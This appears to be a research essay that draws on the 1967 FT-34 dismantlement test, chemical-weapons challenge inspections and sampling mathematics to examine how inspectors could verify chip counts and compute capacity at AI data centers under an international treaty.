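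The perfect score at A5 is weaker evidence than the field results. The specialists had the relevant facts printed in a booklet, so they didn't have to notice anything, operate an unreliable instrument or deal with an escort. Even so, they caught a smaller share of the fakes than the officers had at A2, A3 and A4, and only a slightly larger share at A1. Their rates from A1 to A4 were 8%, 23%, 23% and 58%, although they almost never mistook a real weapon for a fake. When the agency plotted correct calls against the value of the secrets revealed, it averaged the field and paper results for A1 to A4. The top of the curve, 100% correct with revealed secrets valued at 445, came from the paper exercise alone, because nobody carried out an A5 inspection in the field.

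Physicists have since looked for ways around the trade-off. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes proposals from 2014 and 2016 for confirming that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested a system of this kind, in which a genuine item should produce the same reading at every detector, so the readings reveal nothing about its shape. The system passed a valid test object and distinguished it from four altered ones, though the evidence against one of the four was much weaker. The objects were patterns of aluminum and steel, and no host was trying to rig the detectors.

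### False readings in the host's laboratories

According to the commission's memo, the US government had decided that it would not matter whether the Soviets destroyed real weapons, as long as they transferred the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium. This was one reason the commission's staff had doubted the test's value, and they still doubted it afterward. If the staff were right about the treaty, the inspectors' laboratory work mattered more than their ability to spot a fake bomb, and they did much worse in the laboratory.

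Analysts check a uranium sample in three steps. A chemical test measures how much of the sample is uranium, a spectrograph identifies the impurities, and a mass spectrometer measures what share of the uranium is U-235. The host's staff interfered with all three. During the main exercise at Oak Ridge, they adjusted the mass spectrometer by remote control so that half the samples appeared to contain 2% more U-235 than they did.

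At Rocky Flats, technicians swapped in a chemical of the wrong strength while the inspectors watched, then rigged the impurity test to give a matching result. The plutonium there was so pure that they could only make it look less pure than it was. That would not help someone who was really cheating, but it showed that the method worked.

In a second uranium exercise, the inspectors kept custody of the samples, while the host controlled the equipment. Technicians had mixed iron into some samples beforehand, because iron looks like uranium in the chemical test, and they set the spectrograph to report too little iron. They also hid a second filament, coated with different uranium, inside the mass spectrometer. When the inspectors inserted the filament they had prepared from their own sample, the host remotely heated the hidden one instead. Finally, three professional scientists from the company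 that ran the Oak Ridge plant repeated the exercise against the same tricks.

| Laboratory exercise | Falsified sample operations | Detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plutonium at Rocky Flats | 48 | 3 |
| Uranium at Oak Ridge, main exercise | 32 | 0 |
| Special uranium exercise, LIMA inspectors | 47 | 3 |
| Special uranium exercise, MIKE inspectors | 48 | 1 |
| Special uranium exercise, professional scientists | 12 | 0 |
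| **Total** | **187** | **7** |

Seven out of 187 is a detection rate of about 4%, and most of the seven resulted from the host's mistakes. One team made all three LIMA detections in the special exercise, all because a single trick failed. The inspectors could see iron settling out of the solution, but the rigged spectrograph had malfunctioned and showed too little iron to account for it. Once the staff fixed the instrument, the trick worked. The MIKE detection happened because a technician who hadn't been told enough remarked to his supervisor, in front of the inspectors, that somebody had changed a part in the mass spectrometer the night before.

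The scientists took longer over each sample than the officers had, partly because they were listing ways the host might be cheating, but they still caught none of the twelve falsified operations. Twelve is too few to prove that expertise doesn't help, because inspectors who could catch 20% of such tricks would miss all twelve about 7% of the time.

The agency's summary volume reports no false alarm rate for the laboratories. Of the 504 sample operations, 317 were honest. Readers can't judge how reliable the inspectors' suspicions were without knowing how many of those 317 they questioned.

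The agency nevertheless thought that a 4% detection rate posed a substantial risk to a cheat. Cliff and colleagues explain that if a host commits 20 violations and inspectors have a 4% chance of catching each, they have about a 56% chance of catching at least one. But this assumes the chances are independent, and at Oak Ridge they weren't. One malfunction produced three of the seven detections, and after the repair the same trick succeeded repeatedly. A host that rehearses until its equipment works would face a much lower risk than 56%.

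Specialists who reviewed the test agreed that a host in control of the laboratory could overstate the U-235 content of uranium by about 5% before skilled analysts would probably notice. On a transfer of 60,000 kilograms, a 5% overstatement would let the host keep back nearly 2,900 kilograms.

Inspectors under a real treaty might catch more than 4% of violations, because FT-34 tested particular tricks in rooms the host controlled, and a real inspectorate can draw on other evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews the record of nuclear verification and finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each of the three main kinds of treaty. Those systems also detected the few known attempts at serious violations, though the record would not include violations that nobody discovered.

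### A special building and a separate laboratory

The agency admitted that it had found no comfortable compromise. To be reasonably certain that real weapons were being destroyed, the United States would have to give or obtain complete access to the process. It should build a special facility and allow little access if it wanted to protect its secrets, but inspectors would then have very little confidence in what they saw.

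The more hopeful part of the advice was a special facility where workers would use the same tools for every weapon, cover revealing features, melt or crush the leftover parts before inspectors saw them, and blend the uranium. The agency estimated that these measures would cut the number of classified items exposed from 34 to one at A1 and from 60 to five at A3. At A4 the number would fall only from 112 to 59, because the X-rays would still show the inside of the weapons. Nobody tested whether inspectors would do as well at A3 with these precautions in place.

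For the uranium, the agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory and everything in it. They could set up their own laboratory in the host's country or send the samples home. Keeping custody of the samples had not been enough in the special exercise, because the host could still falsify the reading. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) starts from the host's strong incentive to cheat the measurement. In computing, too, a host that owns the measuring equipment could falsify what inspectors read from it.

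Weighing the material was a poor substitute for good laboratory work. Inspectors compared the weight of the weapons going in with the weight of everything that came out, and in the worst case the two differed by 800 pounds. That was only about 3% of the weight of a batch, but it equaled 93% of the uranium and plutonium in it, so the totals could nearly match even if almost all of that material were missing.

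The agency also wanted another full rehearsal, in the actual building with the actual types of weapon, before any foreign inspector arrived. CLOUD GAP didn't last long enough for such tests to become routine. Cliff and colleagues write that it ended after several members of a mock inspection team died in a helicopter crash. Aftergood (2005), in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*, calls FT-34 scarcely a footnote in the history of nuclear weapons, but he admires the government for testing its policy options at all.

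### What carries over to AI facilities

FT-34's detection rates partly reflect its planners' choices. They built one fake to fail at A2, one at A3, one at A4 and one to pass everywhere, so even minimally competent inspectors were bound to detect more fakes as their access increased. A real host would have no reason to send the first three. It would read the access rules and build only fakes that could pass under them, which in 1967 meant more mock Hawk warheads. If an AI exercise borrowed the 1967 design, placing some undeclared chips where a power meter would reveal them and others where only a visit to the room would, detection would again rise with access for the same reason.

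The inspectors also had an advantage that Soviet inspectors would have lacked, because they were American officers looking at American weapons. The organizers sprayed the weapons in random colors to confuse the inspectors slightly. According to the test's annexes, as quoted by Cliff and colleagues, they had ruled out disguising the weapons properly because it would have taken too much time and money. This advantage matters less for AI because companies in different countries often buy the same commercial accelerators, so a foreign inspector might know the hardware as well as the host does.

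Every batch contained fakes, so the test gives a false alarm rate for individual weapons but can't show what inspectors would have concluded after visiting an entirely honest host.

The secrecy figures err in the other direction. The organizers wanted to know what an unprepared plant would give away, so they made almost no attempt to hide the secrets connected with the test weapons. An AI company that had covered its labels, cleared its screens and moved its customers' equipment would presumably reveal much less, but the 1967 figures don't show how much less. The order of the findings may still be useful. A company might check what inspectors could learn on the way to a server before it argues about whether they may open it.

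FT-34 also tested a different task from the one in the locked fifth hall. The host showed the inspectors all 72 weapons and asked whether they were real. Inspectors did look for nuclear material hidden in the plants beforehand, but the organizers hadn't hidden any. The closest AI equivalent is a host that presents new accelerators as an older, slower model. FT-34 provides no detection rate for a host that hides its extra accelerators.

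It offers even less for a forbidden training run. Inspectors with enough access can take a bomb apart and find out what it is, because it doesn't change from one day to the next. But an accelerator that was training a forbidden model on Monday can be used to answer customers' questions on Tuesday. Inspectors who arrive on Tuesday could open every server without learning how the servers were used on Monday, unless they have a record that the host couldn't alter.

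## Delay, site boundaries and sampled rooms in chemical-weapons trial inspections

A host that knows inspectors are coming can remove evidence before they arrive. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it may have five days between learning which site they will visit and letting them in. The negotiators accepted this delay, along with several limits on what inspectors may see, so that states could protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. British officials rehearsed such inspections at government sites during the negotiations, and in 2002 a workshop of experts talked through a fictional inspection from start to finish.

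### From the accusation to the front gate

A challenge inspection begins when one member state suspects another of a violation and asks the treaty's inspectorate, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to look at a particular site. The site can be anywhere in the suspected country, whether or not its government has declared it. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request it finds frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

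*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reprints the timetable and summarizes what the 28 experts at the workshop thought of it. No state had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, so the experts had to rely on the treaty's text, trials and their experience of other inspections.

These are the latest times the treaty allows at a site the host has not declared, counted from when the inspectors reach the country's point of entry, usually an airport.

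| Deadline | What happens | Legitimate reason | Opening for a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want | Time to arrange escorts and transport | It can start removing evidence |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts logging vehicles that leave the site | The site can keep working | The suspect keeps the log |
| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the proposed boundary or offers another | Keeping inspectors' instruments away from sensitive buildings | A larger area to search |
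| 36 hours after arrival | The host delivers the inspectors to the boundary | Time to examine their equipment | Another day without outside monitors |
| 108 hours after arrival | The inspectors go in | Time to find the owner and a map, and to secure unrelated secrets | Time to clean, move or disguise things |
| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | Less disruption and exposure | It can wait for them to leave |

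On this schedule, nobody has to record what leaves the site in the first 24 hours after the host learns the site's location. For the next 24 hours, the only record may be the host's own, which the OPCW considered "utterly lacking in credibility," according to Tucker. The inspectors can't post their own people at the gates until two days after the host learns the location.

The treaty requires the host to grant access as soon as possible, and within 108 hours at most. The US Defense Department treated the full 108 hours as an absolute right, although others disputed this. An honest host may therefore use all 108 hours, so inspectors can't treat the delay as evidence of cheating.

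A host has much less time at a site it has declared. It must bring the inspectors to the boundary within 24 hours, and at most kinds of declared site the briefing before access may last no more than three hours. The total is 27 hours, compared with 108 at an undeclared site. The difference is reasonable, because staff at a declared site expect visits from chemical inspectors, while staff at a naval base might never have thought about one. But the longest delay then applies at undeclared sites, where a state would presumably put a secret weapons plant.

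Inspectors looking for chemical weapons have some protection against delay, because chemicals can leave traces in equipment after workers have cleaned it. The Conference on Disarmament (1990), the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, lists a paper East Germany submitted that year on using trace analysis to exploit these "memory effects" in challenge inspections. A five-day wait would be worse for inspectors looking for a forbidden training run, because the host could delete the files within hours.

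### The boundary and the parking lot

The accusing state draws the first boundary on a map. The host can propose a different one, which must enclose all of the first and should normally stay close to it. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's boundary is used.

Honest hosts may want a wider boundary because inspectors can take air and soil samples and point instruments inward from a band up to 50 meters wide just outside it. Moving the line outward keeps those instruments farther from a sensitive building. The workshop's experts thought a host might also want to spread the search over more ground. A larger site gives the host more places to put whatever it has taken out of the suspect building without moving it through a gate. The inspectors can hold out for a smaller area, but arguing takes time they could have spent watching the exits.

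Evidence can also leave through exits that inspectors are watching. Inspectors may examine departing trucks, subject to managed access, but they have no right to search people or private cars, which protects employees going home. In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, the inspection coincided with a change of shift and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors couldn't check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums. This made sense if they were looking for bulk chemicals, but, as Tucker notes, incriminating documents could have left in someone's car. At an AI facility, a box of accelerators could leave the same way.

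### What the British trials were for

Britain carried out six practice challenge inspections at government-owned sites in two years. Archie Hamilton, a defense minister, told Parliament that they were meant to test whether Britain could show that it was complying while protecting its legitimate national security interests, and to provide lessons for the negotiators (Hansard, 1990). A year earlier, his colleague William Waldegrave had similarly said that the trials would test the idea in practice so that negotiators could write rules that worked (Hansard, 1989).

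Both ministers were describing a problem for an honest host, and neither mentioned testing whether inspectors could catch a cheat. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), an article by a technical adviser to the British delegation, doesn't mention a planted violation, and neither do the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office presented to the 2002 workshop. None of these accounts gives a detection rate. The first place to look for one is the United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a 25-page analysis of the six inspections. CBW Events' catalogue, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, lists two further reports from 1991, one on a pair of joint inspections with Germany and one on civil chemical plants.

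It isn't established that the host hid a violation in any of the British trials. As Cooper and Walker describe them, the trials resemble the UK-Norway visits more than the American test of 1967.

The trials did teach hosts a lot about handling inspectors. Walker's first lesson was that a host that prepares carefully can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. He also advised hosts to find the right answer to a question before replying, and to be open wherever they had no security concern, because this built credibility. But when a host seemed too helpful, the inspectors became suspicious and felt that it was leading them.

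Cooper says hosts should cultivate goodwill because inspectors who have received reasonable explanations are likely to be more tactful about secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and will probably leave sooner. He recommends that the host decide in advance on the minimum it has to hide, begin with a fairly restrictive offer and give ground in stages until it reaches that minimum. A host with a secret stock of nerve gas could follow the same advice and include the nerve gas in its minimum.

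Walker also advised the inspectors to look for anomalies, follow paper trails and corroborate whatever the host told them. He warned them to stay alert to ways the host might be evading them, since important clues are easy to miss.

Other countries also held trials. The Conference on Disarmament's documents for 1990 include reports of trial challenge inspections from the Soviet Union, both German states, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia and France. Britain kept holding them after the treaty came into force, to help the OPCW prepare for a real request, according to the *CWC inspection guide* (2001), a British leaflet for sites that might receive inspectors. Tucker considers the trials constructive but says that they all used small teams of about ten, while a large site might need many more. A trial in Brazil exposed a basic language problem. Some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke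 Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard.

### An observer with a list

In one British trial, somebody on the visitors' side had a hidden purpose. The treaty lets the accusing state send an observer, who accompanies the inspectors, receives information from them and can make recommendations. The observer represents the accusing government and doesn't have the inspectors' duty to protect sensitive information. The host may refuse an observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

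According to Tucker, the person playing the observer was particularly energetic and had an intelligence mission, with a list of things to find out. The host responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and angrily accused the host of trying to conceal essential information.

The host had a good reason to restrict the observer but couldn't easily explain it in public, and the confinement looked like evidence of guilt. The workshop's experts recommended giving an observer enough access to certify that the inspectors had been thorough. Tucker doesn't report how many items on the list the observer obtained before or despite the confinement. That number would have measured how well the host's protective measures worked against someone trying to get around them.

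An AI exercise could include a similar player, especially if the inspectors under the real agreement would be officials of a rival government. If inspectors notice confidential information only by chance, such as a customer's name on a label, the exercise will make the host's precautions look better than they are.

### The British solution: let the inspectors choose

During the early British trials, inspectors had to argue for each small increase in access. Sometimes they argued at length to enter a building and found it empty, which made them more suspicious and led them to demand more access. To avoid these disputes, the British hosts devised random selective access, in which the host limits how many rooms or buildings the inspectors may enter but lets them choose which ones.

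Cooper describes two cases. In one, at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could choose 20% of the bunkers in a high-security area to enter, then had to wait while the hosts covered sensitive features inside. Anyone going in or out during that time had to pass a check to show that they weren't removing anything. Some of the chosen bunkers did contain nuclear weapons. The inspectors had no portable instruments to examine them, but Cooper says that instruments available later could easily have shown that the weapons' payloads weren't chemical.

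The second site designed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided its most sensitive building into about forty zones, which didn't always follow the walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them. In the chosen zones, the hosts covered only equipment and areas that they considered too small to hold anything relevant to the treaty. They divided some very sensitive zones again and offered a percentage of the smaller parts. One inspector was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper, the restrictions prevented the team from working out the building's purpose or the types and quantities of material in it.

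That is a good result for secrecy. But inspectors can miss a violation even when the host can't predict which zones they will pick, so Cooper is wrong to infer from this unpredictability that their free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. Suppose that the inspectors pick eight of forty zones and the host has hidden something in one of them. If their choice is effectively random, they will miss it four times out of five. The host would have to spread its violation over 12 zones before the inspectors had a 95% chance of entering at least one. If the host subdivides the zones and the inspectors see only 20% of the parts within 20% of the zones, the chance that they visit any particular part falls to 4%.

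Cooper's argument works better as a claim about deterrence. A government might not risk even a 20% chance of exposure, particularly if inspectors could come back. But the inspectors would then be relying on the host's caution, and a clean sample would add little evidence that the host was complying. The host also draws the zones, so it can make sure whatever it is hiding fits inside a single zone.

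### Five of fifteen rooms at Chamberlain

The 2002 workshop used a fictional inspection, written by Thomas Cataldo of the US Defense Department, in which the host applied the technique more strictly. The experts discussed it stage by stage around a table, without inspecting a real building. The scenario does not specify whether the host was cheating, so nobody could have scored the inspectors' verdict either.

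In the story, the United States suspects the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon (D.I.R.E.) of making chemical weapons at the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared complex with about 50 structures on some 700 acres. D.I.R.E. uses nearly every available delay. It proposes a larger boundary, keeps the first four inspectors in the airport area until the other 26 and their equipment arrive, and opens the site after exactly 108 hours.

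The workshop's experts expected each of the thirty inspectors to spend eight hours a day inspecting, eight on reports and support, and eight resting, so about ten would be on active duty at any moment. Three or four groups of two or three would have to watch the gates and important buildings. If these groups come from the ten on duty, at most four people are left to search the site. Over 84 hours, they could spend less than seven person-hours on each structure.

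D.I.R.E. appears to help by sending all the workers home and leaving only the manager, which lets the inspectors seal every gate but one. But the workers' absence also leaves the inspectors with almost nobody to interview, and with no workers who might accidentally reveal something, as the technician did in the American test of 1967.

Chemical analysis doesn't help the fictional inspectors much. D.I.R.E. refuses to let them sample drums of apparent waste and offers water from the treatment plant instead, on condition that they use "blinding" software that hides part of the result. At the strictest setting, the real software reported only whether a listed chemical was present, without naming it, so the analyst couldn't tell whether the machine was working properly. It could not report chemicals that were not on the treaty's lists, including any new nerve agent. The OPCW thought inspectors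 could realistically collect and analyze only about five to seven samples on site during an inspection, so they could not take many that were unlikely to show anything.

On the third day, the inspectors reach a research laboratory with 15 rooms. D.I.R.E. says that the laboratory does confidential government work and allows them into five rooms, chosen at random by number. All five are empty and dimly lit, with fume hoods. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a central hallway and asks to see it. The hosts refuse because it wasn't selected in the draw.

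If one room contains evidence, the chance that the draw includes it is 5 in 15, or one in three. If two rooms do, the chance that the draw misses the first is 10/15, and the chance that it then misses the second is 9/14. The chance of missing both is the product, 3/7, so the inspectors enter at least one of the two rooms with probability 4/7, or about 57%. The same method gives the other figures in this table, which also covers the British building.

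| Rooms or zones with evidence | Inspectors enter at least one (5 of 15 rooms) | Inspectors enter at least one (8 of 40 zones) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 57% | 36% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 69% |

Sampling works well only if the host has to spread the violation out, and a host that knows the rule will try to fit it in a single room. If the host succeeds, even searching 14 of the 15 rooms would give the inspectors only a 93% chance of finding the violation. The same calculation applies to sampling racks in a data center.

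These figures are also upper limits on the detection rate, because inspectors may enter the right room and fail to recognize the evidence. If they recognized it 60% of the time, their one-in-three chance would fall to one in five. The figures also assume that the evidence stays in the room. D.I.R.E. had known the location for a week when the inspectors reached the laboratory, and it could have removed the evidence long before anyone drew numbers to select the rooms.

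Inspectors who find nothing in five rooms should therefore become only slightly less suspicious. Suppose that 10% of hosts are cheating, as in the earlier example of the locked hall, and that each cheating host has left evidence in one of 15 rooms. If inspectors search five rooms at random and find nothing, the probability that the host is cheating falls from 10% to about 7%. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, made the general point in UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum* (1999) that an on-site inspection can confirm that nothing irregular appears to be happening at one place and time, but can't exclude a violation.

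At the end of the story, D.I.R.E.'s deputy foreign minister says the inspectors found no credible evidence and demands that the United States pay for the costs, lost profits and bad publicity. The workshop's experts thought that a state requesting an inspection should explain publicly beforehand that finding no proof would not mean the host was fully compliant. They doubted that a real violator would let inspectors into a building full of chemical shells, because refusing would do it less political damage, so inspectors could realistically hope to find at most a "whiff of cordite."

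### Why the draw blocks the clue

The high-security area at Chamberlain was a weak clue, like the locked fifth hall. The refusal follows from how a random draw protects secrets. Every room has the same one-in-three chance of a visit, however interesting it looks. If inspectors could add any room that caught their attention, they would always visit the most heavily guarded ones, which are the most likely to hold an honest host's secrets. So the host can't let them follow clues without giving up much of the protection.

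The treaty describes random selective access as letting inspectors pick a given number or percentage of buildings "of their choice," without requiring a lottery, and it allows the same approach inside a building. The British inspectors had that choice. Inspectors who choose for themselves can act on anything suspicious they have seen so far, and if they hold back one or two choices, they can act on what they see later. If the host refuses access, the treaty requires the host to make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion some other way.

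Some of the workshop's experts thought that D.I.R.E. had probably misused the technique, even though the fictional inspectors had agreed to it. They thought it suited places that look alike from outside and have the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers, but the rooms of a research laboratory can differ a great deal. Several argued that the inspectors should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before making an "informed" choice of five rooms. Tucker records no separate verdict on the refusal in the hallway. A walk-through would at least have shown the inspectors the high-security area while they still had rooms to choose.

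With an informed choice, the host gives up more secrecy because the inspectors glance into all 15 rooms. It can also work less well than random selection. A concealment team that expects a walk-through will make the room containing the violation look like the dullest in the building and perhaps put an impressive lock on a different one. If the inspectors then choose the five most suspicious rooms, their chance of entering the room with the violation could fall from one in three to almost zero.

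Inspectors could choose three rooms themselves and draw the other two by lot. A conspicuous room would be among the first three. A room they overlooked would still have a one-in-six chance of a visit, because the draw takes two of the remaining 12. Whether this works better than drawing all five by lot depends on how often a concealment team can make the room with the violation look ordinary. Nobody measured that at Chamberlain, because there was no building and no concealment team.

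## Hiding chips and cluster capacity from visiting inspectors

Inspectors at a data center have an advantage over inspectors at a chemical plant, because accelerators are separate objects that can be counted and can carry serial numbers. But the count will be too low if the host keeps some of the chips behind a locked door or trucks them out the day before the inspection. Even a correct count will mislead inspectors if the labels understate what the chips can do.

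### How inspectors would count

The simplest published scheme is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Countries report where their AI data centers are and how many accelerators each one holds, and they update the report whenever an owner sells or moves chips. Inspectors then visit and use the chips' unique identifiers to check that a random sample of the reported chips is present. If they worry that the host will move chips after they leave, they can install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, and monitor the exits jointly with the host. The paper estimates that joint monitoring of the exits could start within two years.

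Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors confirm that the site uses only approved chip models, that its total computing power is under the limit, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The tampering check matters most if the agreement relies on security features built into the chips. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would need to examine chips at random for signs of interference unless those features are tamper-proof.

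*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it warns that inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. It cites an earlier framework for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and monitoring designed to detect active deception. Its developers described the framework's highest levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible," so catching a deceptive host is much further from being ready than counting chips for a cooperative one.

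If the host has sold or moved declared chips, inspectors who ask to see serial numbers chosen at random from the host's list will eventually notice that some are missing. But undeclared chips aren't on the list, so to find them, inspectors have to sample places, such as racks and rooms, and compare what they find with the declaration.

### Checking the count against power, cooling and cables

Where inspectors can't enter, they can compare the declaration with the equipment that serves the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts of power, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that researchers often use as a standard of comparison.

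At that rate, the small site in the earlier illustration would need about 307 kilowatts for its 256 declared accelerators. The 64 undeclared accelerators would add 77 kilowatts, or 25%, which a decent meter should show. At a site with 10,000 declared accelerators, the same 64 would add about 0.6%, and a warm afternoon could change the cooling load by more than that. Wasil and colleagues also think that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations.

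The host can also switch off its undeclared chips while the inspectors are reading the meter. Removing the transformers and chillers that serve those chips is harder, so inspectors can ask why a hall declared at 2 megawatts has cooling equipment for 4. There may be an innocent reason, since operators install spare equipment in case something fails and build ahead of demand. Inspectors can also ask why a thick bundle of fiber runs into a room that supposedly holds a few office servers, though some operators, such as banks, might have a legitimate explanation.

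According to the notes accompanying a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), power draw, heat and network traffic measured at the perimeter can give "some clues" about what a data center is doing. For reasonable assurance, inspectors would probably need some combination of tamper-proof cameras, monitoring mechanisms on the chips and people on site. A mismatch is probably most useful to inspectors as grounds for asking to enter one particular room, which is easier for a host to accept than a request to enter all of them.

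### Scenarios for an exercise

The table gives five example scenarios that a control team could use. It leaves out how a host would carry them out.

| What the host hides | False claim | Access limit that shelters it | Independent observation that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared accelerators | "That room holds a customer's ordinary servers" | The room is closed to protect the customer | Power and cooling supplied to the room, measured from outside; suppliers' delivery records |
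| Newer, faster chips | "These are an older model" | Inspectors may read labels but not open servers or run anything | The chip maker's record for each serial number; close examination of a random sample |
| A link between clusters | "These two clusters are separate" | Network rooms and diagrams are off limits for security reasons | Tracing cables between the halls; measuring how much data they can carry |
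| Surplus chips that leave before the visit and return after it | "What you see is all we have" | The notice period, with nobody watching the exits | Delivery records that exceed the count; an unannounced second visit |
| Declared chips that have gone elsewhere | "Everything on the list is still here" | Inspectors may look at the equipment but not switch it on | A short test on randomly chosen servers; camera recordings from before the visit |

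An observation only helps if the host doesn't control it. After the American laboratory tests of 1967, nobody should rely on a meter that the host owns and calibrates. The inspectors could bring their own meter or ask the electricity company, although a cheating state may control that too. Foreign suppliers' records are more useful because the state is less likely to control them. In an exercise, the control team has to decide which of these outsiders would tell the truth and write that into the scenario.

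Inspectors might check a claim about performance by running a standard calculation on a few chips and timing it. If the chips finish faster than the declared model could, the host has lied. If they finish at the expected speed, they may still be faster than declared, because a host can run a fast chip slowly. The test gives only a lower bound on a chip's performance, so inspectors checking a cap on capacity also have to identify the chip itself.

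The scenario in which declared chips have disappeared resembles a case from March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China in violation of export controls. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants had massive quantities of them sent on to China. To deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, they allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which were replicas that didn't work. Prosecutors say some of these dummies, with labels and serial number stickers attached, were also meant for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

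One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, according to an October court filing reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The manufacturer was Super Micro, whose co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

The Justice Department's account doesn't give the outcome of either the audit or the inspection, so the case shows what a motivated buyer may try but not how often it works. It also involved hiding that chips were missing, whereas a host under a cap would be hiding chips it had. Still, inspectors who count boxes and read stickers could approve a warehouse full of replicas. Even a brief test would expose a server that doesn't work, but access rules that forbid inspectors to switch anything on would rule that out.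 An exercise could measure how much difference such a test makes.

### One thousand racks

Inspectors at a large site can't open everything, so they will sample, as the chemical inspectors did with rooms. Suppose a data center has 1,000 racks, and 50 of them contain hardware that contradicts the declaration. The inspectors pick racks at random, and we assume for now that opening a rack always reveals any violation inside.

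The calculation is the same as for the rooms at Chamberlain, starting with 950/1,000 × 949/999. The chance of missing all 50 bad racks falls just below 5% once inspectors have checked 57. The share of bad racks matters much more than the size of the site. With 500 bad racks out of 10,000, inspectors would need to check 59 to do as well. If only five of the 1,000 racks were bad, they would need to check 450.

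Suppose the host excludes 100 racks because they contain secrets. If the exclusions have nothing to do with the violation, the 100 racks are in effect a random selection, and a sample of 57 from the other 900 still has a 95% chance of finding a bad rack. If the host puts all 50 bad racks among the 100, the chance is zero, even if the inspectors open all 900 of the others. They will probably be more confident after opening 900 clean racks than after opening 57, although neither search could have found anything.

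| Exclusions | Chance that 57 sampled racks include a bad one |
|---|---:|
| None | 95% |
| 100 racks, chosen without regard to the violation | 95% |
| 100 racks, including all 50 bad ones | 0% |
| 20 racks, all of them bad | 84% |

The last row shows what the inspectors gain by limiting exclusions. If the host may exclude only 20 racks, at least 30 bad ones stay in the pool, and inspectors can get back to 95% by sampling 92 racks. But a host that knows the limit can shrink the violation to fit it. With 32 accelerators per rack, a limit of 20 racks leaves room for 640 undeclared accelerators, compared with 3,200 under a limit of 100. Negotiators would have to decide whether 640 accelerators are enough to worry about. They would also have to deal with an honest host that has 100 genuinely sensitive racks and would have to expose 80 of them or move them elsewhere.

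Alternatively, the inspectors could draw their sample before the host names any exclusions. They pick 57 racks, and the host then has to open each one or refuse. There is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one bad rack, so a cheating host will very likely have to refuse a specific request. A refusal doesn't prove a violation, though, because an honest host with 100 sensitive racks would refuse about six of the 57 on average, the same number as a cheating host with 50 bad racks and 50 sensitive ones. If a refusal has no consequences, drawing first achieves very little. The inspectors also have to draw the sample on the spot, because a host that learns the rack numbers the night before can remove the evidence from those racks.

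Drawing first becomes much more useful when inspectors can take another measurement of every rack the host refuses to open. They might read its power draw, weigh it or count its network cables. If this exposes a bad rack 60% of the time and the results are independent from rack to rack, the inspectors have about an 83% chance of catching the host. The chance falls to about 57% if a disguise that works on one rack works on all of them, which may be more realistic because a host would presumably disguise every rack in the same way. Both figures also apply when the inspectors can open every rack they draw but recognize a violation only 60% of the time.

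The inspectors could measure all 100 excluded racks and skip the draw, but this would expose more information and produce more false alarms. If the measurement wrongly flags 1% of innocent racks, an honest host with 100 excluded racks has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. With six refused racks, the chance is about 6%. Combining an early draw with a second measurement therefore looks better than using either alone. This conclusion depends on how often the second measurement exposes a bad rack and how often it flags an innocent one, and an exercise could test both.

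### Why a correct count doesn't settle capacity

Even if inspectors correctly count 1,000 accelerators, the number the host declared, they still don't know how much computing the site can do.

A cluster's computing capacity can differ severalfold depending on the type of chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that AI chips deliver about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year. If that rate holds, chips three years newer can do about four times as much computing on the same electricity. A host could therefore pass newer chips off as the older model and hide the extra capacity from inspectors who check only the number of chips and their power use.

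Inspectors also need to know which chips to count. The paper adopts the definition in US export controls, which is based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether its maker markets it for data centers. The US government has already had to revise that definition. The paper warns that developers might one day pool consumer gaming chips for large training runs, and an inventory of data-center accelerators would miss those chips.

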